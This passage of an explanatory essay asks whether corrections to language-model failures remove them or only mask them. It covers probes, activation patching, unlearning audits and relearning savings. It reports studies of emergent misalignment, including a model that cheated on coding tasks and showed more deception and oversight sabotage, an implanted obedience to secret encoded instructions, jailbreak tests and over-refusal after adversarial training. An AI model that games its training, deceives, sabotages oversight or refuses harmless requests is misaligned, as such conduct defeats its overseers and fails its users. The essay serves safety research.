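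## What probes and interventions show about the inside of a corrected model

If a corrected model still arrives at 5 for 18 − 12 but reliably replaces it with 6, testing it on new questions will not reveal the override. Researchers can instead look for the wrong answer in the model's activations, or disable the suspected correction and see what the model answers.

### What a linear probe measures

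A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations without changing the model. To detect sycophancy, they could collect conversations in which a model gave in to the user and others in which it did not, and record the activations $h$ at one layer just before each answer. They then train the probe to tell the two kinds apart. It computes

$$p = \operatorname{sigmoid}(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \operatorname{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

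where $w$ contains one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $p$ is the estimated probability that the model is about to give in.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, and training gives the probe $w = (1.5,\ 0.5,\ -1)$ and $b = -1$. For a conversation with $h = (2,\ -1,\ 0.5)$, the sum is $3 - 0.5 - 0.5 - 1 = 1$, so $p \approx 0.73$. For a conversation with $h = (0.5,\ 1,\ 1)$, the sum is $-0.75$, so $p \approx 0.32$. A real layer has thousands of activations, so its probe has thousands of weights.

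With that many weights, a probe can score well by memorizing. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used the same tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. Grammatical knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

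| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large network is nearly as good at the meaningless one. Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 versus 26.0). Comparing a probe's accuracy before and after a fix can mislead in the same way, since accuracy might drop only because the fix made individual words harder to recognize.

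Control tasks have their own weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that got 74.48% of random tags right, which would make it the least selective of those compared, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random tags is due to the probe alone. A probe can memorize a word's tag only if the activations identify the word, so a low selectivity score doesn't show how much of the success is due to the probe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, interprets a low score as meaning that one can't tell whether the probe relied on the property of interest or on something else.

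A probe's control should test for whatever shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when researchers copy them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. To test for this, the researchers shuffled the labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls. A sycophancy probe would need a similar control for wording. If the model gave in mostly when a professor stated the opinion, the probe could do well just by detecting mentions of a professor.

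### Readable information may not be used

Even a selective probe shows only that information is present in the activations. An honest model has to represent the user's claim that the answer is 5 in order to reject it, so a probe could find the 5 in its activations too. Elazar and colleagues (2021) tested whether models use the information that probes can read. Their method, amnesic probing, removes a property from the activations and measures how much worse the model's predictions become. They found that how well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much the model relied on it.

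Information can remain in a model even when one measurement no longer detects it. *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed this for two methods of reducing gender bias in word vectors, the lists of numbers that many earlier language programs used to represent words. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) measured a word's gender bias by its position along the direction between "she" and "he". They set that position to zero for words such as "nurse", which eliminated the bias by their measure. Zhao and colleagues (2018) instead trained new vectors that concentrated gender in a single number, which users could leave out.

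Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words most biased in the original vectors, half toward each gender, and had an algorithm sort them into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. Guessing would be 50% accurate in both tests.

| Debiasing method | Groups match gender, before and after | Classifier accuracy, before and after |
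|---|---|---|
| Set the gender direction to zero | 99.9% → 92.5% | 98.25% → 88.88% |
| Put gender in one number and drop it | 100% → 85.6% | 98.65% → 96.53% |

After debiasing, "nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The grouping result is more convincing than the classifier result because the grouping algorithm had no labels to memorize. But some of what remains may be hard to call bias. Nurses do have a lot in common with caregivers, and any vectors that reflect this will let a classifier guess which words leaned female before debiasing. Gonen and Goldberg show that this information survived, and they warn that a resume-screening program could pick up on it. They did not test such a program, so their result does not show that discrimination would return.

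### What an intervention can establish

To find out whether a model uses some information, researchers have to change it and watch the behavior. The simplest change is to erase the direction that a probe reads:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w.$$

Now $w \cdot h' = 0$ for every input, so the old probe always gives the same output. A newly trained probe may still detect the property in another direction, as it could in the word vectors. In amnesic probing, researchers therefore repeatedly train a new probe and erase its direction until no linear probe works. LEACE (Belrose et al., 2023) does this in one step by making the average activations of the two classes equal while changing the activations as little as possible. No linear probe can then do better than one that ignores the activations, although a nonlinear probe might.

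If erasing a direction changes the behavior and erasing a random one does not, the model was using something in that direction. In a similar intervention on hiring decisions, Karvonen and Marks gave every candidate the same value along the race direction, and racial gaps shrank. If the behavior does not change, the result is harder to interpret, since the model may have the same information in a nonlinear form or recompute it in a later layer.

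Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. To study a fix, researchers can run the original and fixed models on the same input, copy one layer's activations from one model to the other, and let the remaining layers finish. If copying from the original into the fixed model brings the failure back, the fixed model's later layers can still turn the old activations into the old behavior, though the fixed model might never produce such activations on its own. If the original still fails after receiving the fixed model's activations, those activations must contain enough information for the original's later layers to produce the failure.

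Researchers can also restore some of the model's weights to their values before the correction and check whether the failure returns. If it does, the fix depended on the changes to those weights. If it doesn't, those changes did not matter much.

### A wrapper around an old skill

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues used tasks simple enough that they knew what a model had learned. In one experiment, they trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter, almost always *a*, appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned it to count *b*, using strings with exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could solve the new task by counting the *a*'s as before and adding one.

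The fine-tuned model mostly stopped giving correct counts of *a*, but a linear probe could still read them from its activations. When Jain and colleagues deleted 5 to 15 neurons, the model counted *a* correctly again and got worse at its new task. They call the small addition that fine-tuning built into the weights a wrapper. Together, these results make a good case that the old skill survived, because the probe shows that the count was still there and the deletion shows that the model could still use it. With a higher learning rate (larger changes to the weights at each step), however, fine-tuning could damage the skill itself.

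Retraining also restored the old skill quickly, though it took longer in the model where the researchers found the wrapper. That model needed about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that had learned only to count *b*. Models whose pretraining had covered both letters more evenly recovered the skill in 100 to 1,000 steps.

Jain and colleagues repeated the retraining with models that write short children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Several models still put twists in 31% to 69% of their stories before the retraining began, so the fair comparison uses two versions that started at 12%, the same rate as a model that had never learned twists. These two picked up twists faster than that model, evidently because some trace of the old skill had survived in their weights. After 30 steps, they wrote twists in 56%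 and 44% of their stories, compared with 31% for the model that had never learned them. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%.

### Unlearning that blocks retrieval

Unlearning is fine-tuning meant to make a model lose particular knowledge, such as private or copyrighted text. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, asked which part of the network it changes. Part of each transformer layer adds up stored vectors $v_i$ in varying amounts $m_i$:

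$$M = \sum_i m_i v_i.$$

The vectors $v_i$ are weights, so they are the same for every input, while the network computes the amounts $m_i$ for each input. On a common view, the vectors hold the model's factual knowledge and the amounts determine which facts it retrieves. If unlearning cuts $m_i$ from 2 to 0.1, the fact held in $v_i$ hardly affects the output, although $v_i$ is intact.

The researchers made two 7-billion-weight models unlearn ten well-known concepts each, then restored one component at a time. They scored each repair from 0 to 1 by how much of the gap between the unlearned and original outputs it closed.

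| What the researchers restored | Recovery score |
|---|---|
| Stored vectors | Below 0.001 |
| Amounts, last two or three layers | 0.8 or more |
| Amounts and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

Restoring the stored vectors made almost no difference, so the unlearning can't have worked by altering them. The high scores after restoring the amounts are weaker evidence that the knowledge survived. Those amounts came from running the original model on the same question, and the last layers are close to the output, so restoring them there supplies much of the original model's answer. The scores might have been high even if the unlearned model could no longer compute those amounts.

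Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, studied skills instead of facts. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on two-choice questions with correct answers, then on the same questions with random answers. On new questions, accuracy fell to the guessing rate of 50% for some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, but stayed at 86% for easy science questions and 69% for everyday physical reasoning. Training on random answers to science questions even made the model worse at judging sentence pairs, while it still answered other science questions correctly.

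After the forgetting, linear probes could still separate right from wrong answers about as well as before, even on tasks where the model now guessed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the forgetting was shallow. Their procedure makes a shallow result more likely, because they stopped training as soon as accuracy fell below 50%, so they probed models that had only just begun to guess. Longer training might have changed the activations more.

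Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, had something that both earlier studies of unlearning lacked, a comparison model that never learned the facts. They patch activations into the original model and measure how much the log-probability of the right answer drops. Patching from the comparison model gives the drop to expect when the knowledge is absent. The erasure score for a layer is

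$$\frac{\text{drop when patching from the unlearned model}}{\text{drop when patching from the comparison model}},$$

limited to the range from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased). At layer 13 of one model that had supposedly unlearned an author's genre, the drops were 0.299 and 1.299, so the score was 0.23.

Averaged over its layers, this example scored 0.209. A popular method called the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's activations directly with the model's final output step, gave it 0.801. That score would suggest that the knowledge was mostly gone, which is the same mistake as with the word vectors. If unlearning shifts the activations, the final output step can no longer decode them, but the remaining layers of the original model can still extract the knowledge from them.

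Fine-tuning does not always leave the knowledge in place. Lee and colleagues found that a cutoff score of 0.77 best separated models that had learned the facts from models that had not. At their best, a method that trains plausible alternative answers scored 0.816, above that cutoff, and a method that trains the model to say "I don't know" scored 0.251. One model trained to say "I don't know" averaged 0.624 on yes-or-no questions but below 0.05 on every other type. These were small models that had learned invented facts in fine-tuning, so the successes may not extend to knowledge from pretraining.

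Misalignment is a tendency, not an ability, so the fact that a corrected model can still represent a villain is not evidence that its misalignment was only masked. It matters more whether that representation becomes active when a user asks an ordinary question.

### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code. To see what had changed inside the model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Their dictionary had 2.1 million features, with 64 in use at a time. People can often work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts that activate it most. The researchers looked for features that had become more active on 44 test prompts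 after fine-tuning.

One such feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the activations of the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misalignment. The increase in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is somewhat weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had picked the feature partly by its increase in some of the same models.

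About 120 examples of secure code were enough to reduce the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and the same number of examples of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%. However, the model corrected with health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one corrected with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain reverses more of the change, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its spread.

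These low scores don't show whether the toxic persona feature also returned to its old level, and other results from the same study are a reason to check. When only 5% of the training data was bad, the feature was already clearly more active, although the misalignment score was still 0%. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but it showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight on other tests.

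Dubiński and colleagues found that models trained on diluted insecure code can look harmless until the prompt contains a coding cue. One would expect the toxic persona feature to be raised in such a model even when it shows no harmful behavior without the cue. To confirm this, researchers would have to measure the feature and test the cue in the same models.

The toxic persona feature is not a complete detector, either. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary human-written answers, some of the resulting models became somewhat incoherent and gave misaligned answers, with little activity in the feature. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared activations before and after misalignment training in four open models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while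 features related to safety and to being an assistant became weaker. Strengthening or weakening single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates. A developer who checks only whether the harmful features have weakened could miss that the safety and assistant features have not recovered.

### Erasing a persona during training and afterwards

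Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, applied erasure to the same failure in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To find the directions to erase, Nadaf had the model read identical responses under two system prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other as cautious. Because only the prompt differed, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker was described. In each of four unrelated subjects, four directions out of 5,120 captured most of this difference, and the sets of directions from different subjects overlapped far more than random sets would.

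Fine-tuning on narrow bad data normally produced 27.7% misaligned answers. When Nadaf erased the persona directions from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0%. Erasing the same number of random directions did not change the rate, so the effect was specific to the persona. Adding the persona to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

The erasure also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on. That is not a problem when the behavior is giving bad advice, but it makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that learned nothing from its training has nothing to generalize. The persona may be needed specifically for broad misalignment, or it may be needed to learn anything from this data.

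Trying to remove the persona after training worked much worse. Nadaf edited the weights in three ways, but the disposition remained each time. After one of the edits, about 97% of the persona signal re-formed in the directions the edit had cleared. Adding the persona to that edited model brought misalignment back as strongly as in an unedited model. Checking the edited weights directly would have missed this. These results all come from one model, so they are weak evidence of how often such edits fail.

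### Putting the old activations back

Patching can also undo misalignment, at least while the patch is in place. In *Representational Inertia*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) took a version of the same Qwen model that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They replaced its activations at one layer with those of the model before that fine-tuning.

| Layer replaced | Misaligned answers | Medical advice score, out of 100 |
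|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | Lower than in the rows below |
| 19 | 13.5% | 46.5 |
| 20 | 5.0% | 58.3 |
| Original model | – | 81.9 |

More than half of the fine-tuned layers came after the replacement, but they did not restore the misalignment. Some of the bad medical advice survived even when most of the broader misalignment was gone, so the two are at least partly separable inside the model. In tests on other models, random noise of the same size did not change the trained behavior, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain the effect.

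The same method can also reverse good training. Sharma and Trivedi replaced activations in six chat models with activations from their base models, and most became more willing to agree with users, seek power and comply with harmful requests. In three of the models, replacing the activations about a fifth to a quarter of the way through the network was enough to restore sycophancy. In the Qwen and OLMo models, the replacement had to be made about halfway through.

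The sycophancy that patching brought back may have come from the base model rather than having survived in the chat models. Sharma and Trivedi make the same point about unlearned knowledge, which they could also bring back by patching. To separate the two explanations, they computed a direction from the unlearned model alone. It recovered part of the lost performance, so some of the knowledge had survived in that model. An equivalent test for sycophancy would use only the chat model's own activations.

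### Does changing the inside make behavior sturdier?

Sharma and Trivedi also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests even while they replaced its activations with the base model's. If resistance to internal changes correlates with real robustness, the model should also resist ordinary attempts to get around its training better. They tested it with 26 kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get a model to comply with a harmful request). They compared it with a model trained on ordinary refusals and one trained by latent adversarial training, in which an algorithm searches for changes to the activations that bring out bad behavior.

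| Training | Refuses with activations replaced | Refuses jailbreaks | Answers harmless requests that look harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 51.0% | 87.6% |
| Ordinary refusals | 60.6% | 68.5% | 85.6% |
| Refusals with activations replaced | 95.4% | 74.6% | 77.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 98.4% | 88.2% | 36.8% |

Models lower in the table resist both internal changes and jailbreaks better, which is encouraging. But the large jump to 95.4% was measured on the kind of disturbance used in training. Against jailbreaks, the same model did only 6 points better than the one trained on ordinary refusals. That gain may be chance, since the ordinary-refusal model's results had a standard deviation of about 7 points over three training runs. Latent adversarial training made a bigger difference, but the model then refused nearly two thirds of the harmless requests. Much of its apparent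 robustness could come from refusing too much, like the sycophancy fix that teaches a model to contradict everyone.

Of these studies, this one comes closest to showing that a deeper internal change makes a fix hold up better. A more decisive experiment would take several fixes that all score zero on the usual test, make internal measurements of each corrected model, and see whether those measurements predict which fixes fail when the cues return. Until that is done, a probe result is most useful alongside a retest of the same model. In the table below, "signs of the failure" means failure-related activity that is stronger than in a comparison model given the same ordinary inputs.

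| Probe result | Retest result | What the pair supports |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of the failure remain | The failure returns | The fix masked the failure. Erasing or patching the signal can show whether it produces the behavior. |
| Signs of the failure remain | The failure stays absent | The model may not use the information, or the retest may have lacked the right cue. GPT-4o with 5% bad training data is an unresolved case. |
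| No signs found | The failure returns | The fix masked the failure and the probe missed it, perhaps because the information is nonlinear or in another direction or layer. |
| No signs found | The failure stays absent | This is the best support for removal, but only over the conditions tested. It is stronger if the probe detected the failure before the fix and a patching test agrees. |

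## How easily a removed behaviour can be relearned

After a fix, a model could pass every retest and a probe could find no trace of the failure, yet the model could start failing again after training on only a handful of examples. In that case the fix has not removed the failure. To test for this, researchers have to retrain the model and measure how much training brings the failure back.

### Ebbinghaus's savings

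The measure comes from Hermann Ebbinghaus, who published the first rigorous experiments on forgetting in 1885. Ebbinghaus learned lists of nonsense syllables by heart, waited, and then timed how long it took to learn them again. Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write the savings after a delay $t$ as

$$Q(t) = \frac{L - L_t}{L},$$

where $L$ is the original effort and $L_t$ the effort of relearning. If a model needed 1,000 training examples to acquire a failure and needs 50 to reacquire it after a fix, the savings are (1,000 − 50) / 1,000 = 95%.

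It is tempting to read this as the share of the failure that is left in the weights. Murre and Chessa show when that would be right. Suppose every second of study adds the same amount $\nu$ to the strength of a memory, and a fraction $f(t)$ of the strength survives the delay. Relearning has to make up the difference:

$$\nu L = \nu L\, f(t) + \nu L_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q(t) = f(t).$$

Savings then equal the surviving fraction, however well the person first learned the list. Ebbinghaus's data fit the assumption of steady learning well. For one set of lists, the formula predicts that 32 repetitions should cut the next day's learning time from 1,270 seconds to about 836, and Ebbinghaus took 863. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* (Murre and Dros, 2015) reports a similar forgetting curve from 70 hours of learning and relearning, although Dros was the only subject.

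Language models do not learn at a steady rate. In one of Jain's story models, plot twists returned mostly in the first 30 of 300 retraining steps. Savings of 95% in a model therefore mean that the failure takes little retraining to bring back, not that 95% of it is still there.

### Some things are quick to learn anyway

The original effort can also be the wrong baseline. People get better at memorizing nonsense syllables with practice, which would look like savings, so Ebbinghaus practised for a long time before starting the experiment. Similarly, a model may have needed most of its original 1,000 examples to learn the answer format, which it still knows. Suppose a comparison model that knows the format but never had the failure learns it from 60 examples. The original model relearns it from 50, so its savings relative to the comparison model are (60 − 50) / 60, or about 17%. If the comparison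 model needs 1,000 examples, the savings are 95%.

Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, compared relearning a partly forgotten fact with learning it for the first time. The facts were invented, such as that the element of a place named Myrorak is zoridium. One copy of a small Qwen model learned the fact, while a control copy read about Myrorak and about zoridium but never learned that they belong together. Both then trained on other new facts until the first copy had forgotten much of what it knew. When Zhou then taught both copies the fact, the first copy needed about 0.7 fewer training steps than the control. New facts took only about four steps, so the savings were about 18%. A third copy, which had learned a wrong element for Myrorak, had no advantage over the control, so practice at answering that question doesn't explain the result.

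The effect is small, and Zhou had to interpolate it between measurements at two and four steps. The first copy also retained the facts slightly better than the control when relearning began, though the effect remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

Speech recognition models can relearn a language faster than other models learn it, even after they seem to have lost it completely. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained models on German and then switched them abruptly to French, to imitate children whose adoptive families speak another language. After 4,000 updates, the models predicted German no better than if they had ignored the audio. But they later relearned it in 14.3% fewer steps than models that had heard only French, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had switched from English to French. The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced the earliest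 layers, which process raw sound, with layers from a model that had never heard German. Similarly, Korean-born adults who grew up in Sweden or the Netherlands relearn the sounds of Korean faster than others learn them, though they don't remember the language.

Ordinary forgetting in a neural network can leave traces that no test of current behavior would find. In both experiments, these traces saved less than a fifth of the effort of learning from scratch. Deliberate attempts to make a model forget often leave much larger traces.

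### Learned fear comes back

Psychologists have studied the return of eliminated responses most closely in experiments on fear. Typically, researchers play a rat a tone followed by a shock until it freezes at the tone alone. They then play the tone without the shock until the rat stops freezing, a procedure called extinction.

The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classical theory of learning, predicts that extinction erases the link between tone and shock. *The computational nature of memory modification* describes wide agreement that this prediction is wrong, because the fear can return without any new pairing of the two. *Age-specific sex effects in extinction of conditioned fear in rodents* lists three ways the fear returns: as time passes (spontaneous recovery), when the animal hears the tone somewhere other than where extinction took place (renewal), or after a reminder such as a mild shock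 (reinstatement). The psychologist Mark Bouton proposes that this happens because extinction creates a second memory, which competes with the first.

Extinguished fear can return with time alone. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* describes an experiment in which Quirk tested rats up to 14 days after extinction. The longer the rats had waited in their home cages, the more fear they showed. Extinguished actions can also return, either after a break or when the action that replaced them is no longer rewarded, as Bernal-Gamboa, Gámez and Podlesnik (2026) describe in *Additivity of resurgence and spontaneous recovery*.

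Renewal closely resembles a conditional failure, with the cage as the cue. Spontaneous recovery has no equivalent in a model with fixed weights. The return of a replaced action might have an equivalent if a developer rewards a model for good behavior in one round of training and stops rewarding it in the next.

If extinction only adds a competing memory, a better treatment would change the original one. Some researchers have tried this by giving a brief reminder shortly before extinction, hoping that a memory is easier to change just after it becomes active. The results are mixed. *Investigating the efficacy of the reminder-extinction procedure to disrupt contextual threat memories* tested 40 people in virtual reality, and their startle responses recovered as much with the reminder as without it. In *A novelty-retrieval-extinction paradigm leads to persistent attenuation of remote fear memories*,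 mice with a month-old fear spent five minutes in an unfamiliar arena before the reminder. Their fear did not return with time, in a new place or after a reminder shock. That group had only nine mice, and the procedure differed from the one used with people, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

### Audits of machine unlearning

Hong's internal analysis suggested that machine unlearning mostly blocks the retrieval of knowledge. Retraining gives more direct evidence. The obvious test is to train the model on the deleted facts and measure how fast it recovers them, but this also teaches it the facts again.

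Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, found a way around this. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of facts, such as the years of events in the 20th century, then retrained it on four fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 doesn't help with the year of an unrelated event. If the model gets the remaining years right, it must have had them all along. They measured

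$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the untaught facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the same facts}},$$

with both models retrained in the same way. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three unlearning methods they tried. If the original model scored 80%, to use an invented figure, the unlearned one would score at least 70%, whereas guessing among four options gives 25%.

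The results were very different for invented birthdays that the model had learned in fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, little more than guessing would produce. These methods may have deleted the birthdays, which would be easier if, as Deeb and Roger suspect, fine-tuning makes superficial changes that are easy to reverse. Or they may have hidden each birthday separately, in which case retraining on some wouldn't bring back the others. When Deeb and Roger tried to build a model that hid facts separately, retraining raised its accuracy from 35% to 83%, so their test can detect at least one form of this hiding.

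The planted failures that researchers use to study fixes come from fine-tuning. A fix that thoroughly removes one may have much less effect on a failure that began in pretraining.

Later audits have examined what makes unlearned knowledge return. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that, with three different unlearning methods, retraining on text with a similar sentence structure restored more of the knowledge than retraining on text about the same topic. A developer who checks later training data only for the forbidden subject could therefore miss the data most likely to restore it. Zhou cites work by Song and colleagues (2026) in which measurements of a model's internals predicted how much unlearned knowledge it would recover, though not reliably which facts. This partly supports the case for probing, because it suggests that internal measurements can predict the results of a retest.

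### The same answers, different weights

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest evidence that training a model to behave as if it had never learned something is not enough to remove what it learned. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities, on both Korean and English text, until the two models' outputs were nearly indistinguishable. Anyone testing only the outputs would have concluded that the Korean was gone. But when Lee and colleagues then trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster.

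A new network that started with random weights and was trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model. This network and the bilingual model had learned to give the same answers, so the difference in how fast they then learned Korean must come from the weights the bilingual model started with. The results were similar for models that had to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

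This suggests a practical method. A developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then trains a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model, which engineers call distillation. The fresh network relearned the unwanted skill far more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never learned it. Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by imitation. They replaced its weights $\theta$ with

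$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its scale. At $\alpha = 0$ the network is intact, and at $\alpha = \beta = 1$ it is entirely new. Higher values of $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method resisted relearning as well as training from scratch on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computation.

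These models had about 100 million weights. On a 2-billion-weight Gemma model, the method slowed relearning but lowered general knowledge scores by nearly 5%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they used text amounting to only 0.015% of the original training data.

Distillation may be riskier for tendencies than for skills, because imitation can pass on a trait that doesn't appear in the outputs, as it did in Clarke's experiment with number lists. The copy in that experiment started with the same weights as its teacher, though, so a randomly initialized network may be safe from this, while a partly damaged one may be less safe.

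### Leaving it out from the start

Developers can also keep the knowledge out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after removing documents about biology that people could misuse. The stricter of their two filters removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, and scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. A filtered model has nothing to relearn, so it is in effect its own comparison model.

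The filtered models still lacked most of the knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about the subject. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining have typically failed within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, disrupts a model's activations when it processes text about the subject. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

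O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 training steps is not many, because anyone equipped to run a hundred could run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to obtain. Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt.

Filtering training data seems to work for knowledge but not for tendencies, which seriously limits its use against most model failures. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data without toxic and harmful text, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than unfiltered models. They suggest that precise facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. The same is presumably true of sycophancy, and a developer could hardly delete every text in which one person gives way to another.

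### Do fixes survive ordinary training?

Later training can undo a fix. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) studied knowledge editing, which changes selected weights directly so that a model gives a new answer, such as that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English. They then fine-tuned the edited models on unrelated tasks such as commonsense questions. For one set of edits, the success rate fell on average by about a sixth in GPT-J and by about 40% in GPT2-XL and Llama 2.

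Results vary widely around these averages. After 1,000 edits with a method called MEMIT, fine-tuning all the weights lowered GPT-J's edit success rate from 99.1% to 98.7% and Llama 2's from 51.4% to 10.2%. With another method, GPT2-XL's rate fell from 97.2% to 18.0%. A developer can't assume that an edit that lasted in one model will last in another.

In a further experiment on Llama 2, the researchers fine-tuned only some of the layers. Before editing, the model gave the desired answers 20% of the time.

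| Layers fine-tuned after editing | Success with 100 edits | Success with 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% |
| All | 98% | 90.6% |
| Only the edited layers | 66% | 57.8% |
| Only the other layers | 72% | 60.3% |

The most surprising result is in the last row, where many edits stopped working even though the edited weights had not changed, because the layers around them had. The later training masked these edits, in the same sense that training can mask a failure. Cheng and colleagues suggest that training fewer layers forces each trained layer to change more.

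When an edit fails, the old answer doesn't necessarily return. In one example, an edit changed the answer from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the answer was London. Losing an edit that corrects a model failure might therefore bring back the old failure or produce a new one, so testing only for the old one isn't enough.

Behaviors that researchers implant by fine-tuning can easily disappear with further, unrelated training. A large Llama model that had learned to obey secret instructions encoded in its prompts did so about four times in five, but less than one time in ten after training on 500 general chat examples, none of which discouraged the behavior. Experiments that test a fix for an implanted failure therefore need a control model that gets the same amount of unrelated training, since any training might have had the same effect. Researchers would also have to measure relearning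 savings to know whether the behavior was gone or only hard to bring out.

Behaviour that a model learns late and from little data generally seems to be fragile, whether it is good or bad. Small fixes to failures from pretraining may therefore not last. The two versions of Li's corrected Qwen model fit this pattern. When de la Fuente and Conmy trained both on general examples, the version that had received extra training on documents lost less of its improvement.

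### If nobody retrains the model

Easy relearning might not matter if a company keeps a model's weights private and never trains it again. Deeb and Roger concede that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach. Plantinga's speech models are an extreme case, since their traces of German had no visible effect until somebody trained the models on German again.

People often retrain models. Anyone can retrain a model with public weights, and some companies let customers fine-tune models whose weights stay private, which is how outside researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code. Developers also keep training their own models to add skills. Retraining can bring a failure back even when nobody intends it to, as the effect of Wikipedia text on circuit breaking shows.

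O'Brien and colleagues cite arguments that resistance to retraining is strong evidence that a model lacks a harmful ability altogether, which matters even if nobody will retrain the model. Quick relearning is weaker evidence that the ability remains, and it doesn't prove that some prompt would bring the failure back. Lee's bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, although its outputs on Korean text had matched those of a model that never knew any. For a private model that won't be trained further, I would put more effort into testing likely cues than into measuring savings in relearning. If other people can train the model, the number of examples it takes to bring the failure back is itself a safety result, and the developer should report it next to the number for a comparison model.

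## Retesting models with less reasoning, more pressure and reworded questions

Even if nobody retrains a corrected model, people will use it under conditions its developers never tested. In studies of human reasoning, one revealing condition is a deadline, such as the three seconds Boissin's participants had to answer a base-rate problem while remembering a pattern of crosses. A language model doesn't feel time pressure, so researchers have to restrict something other than time.

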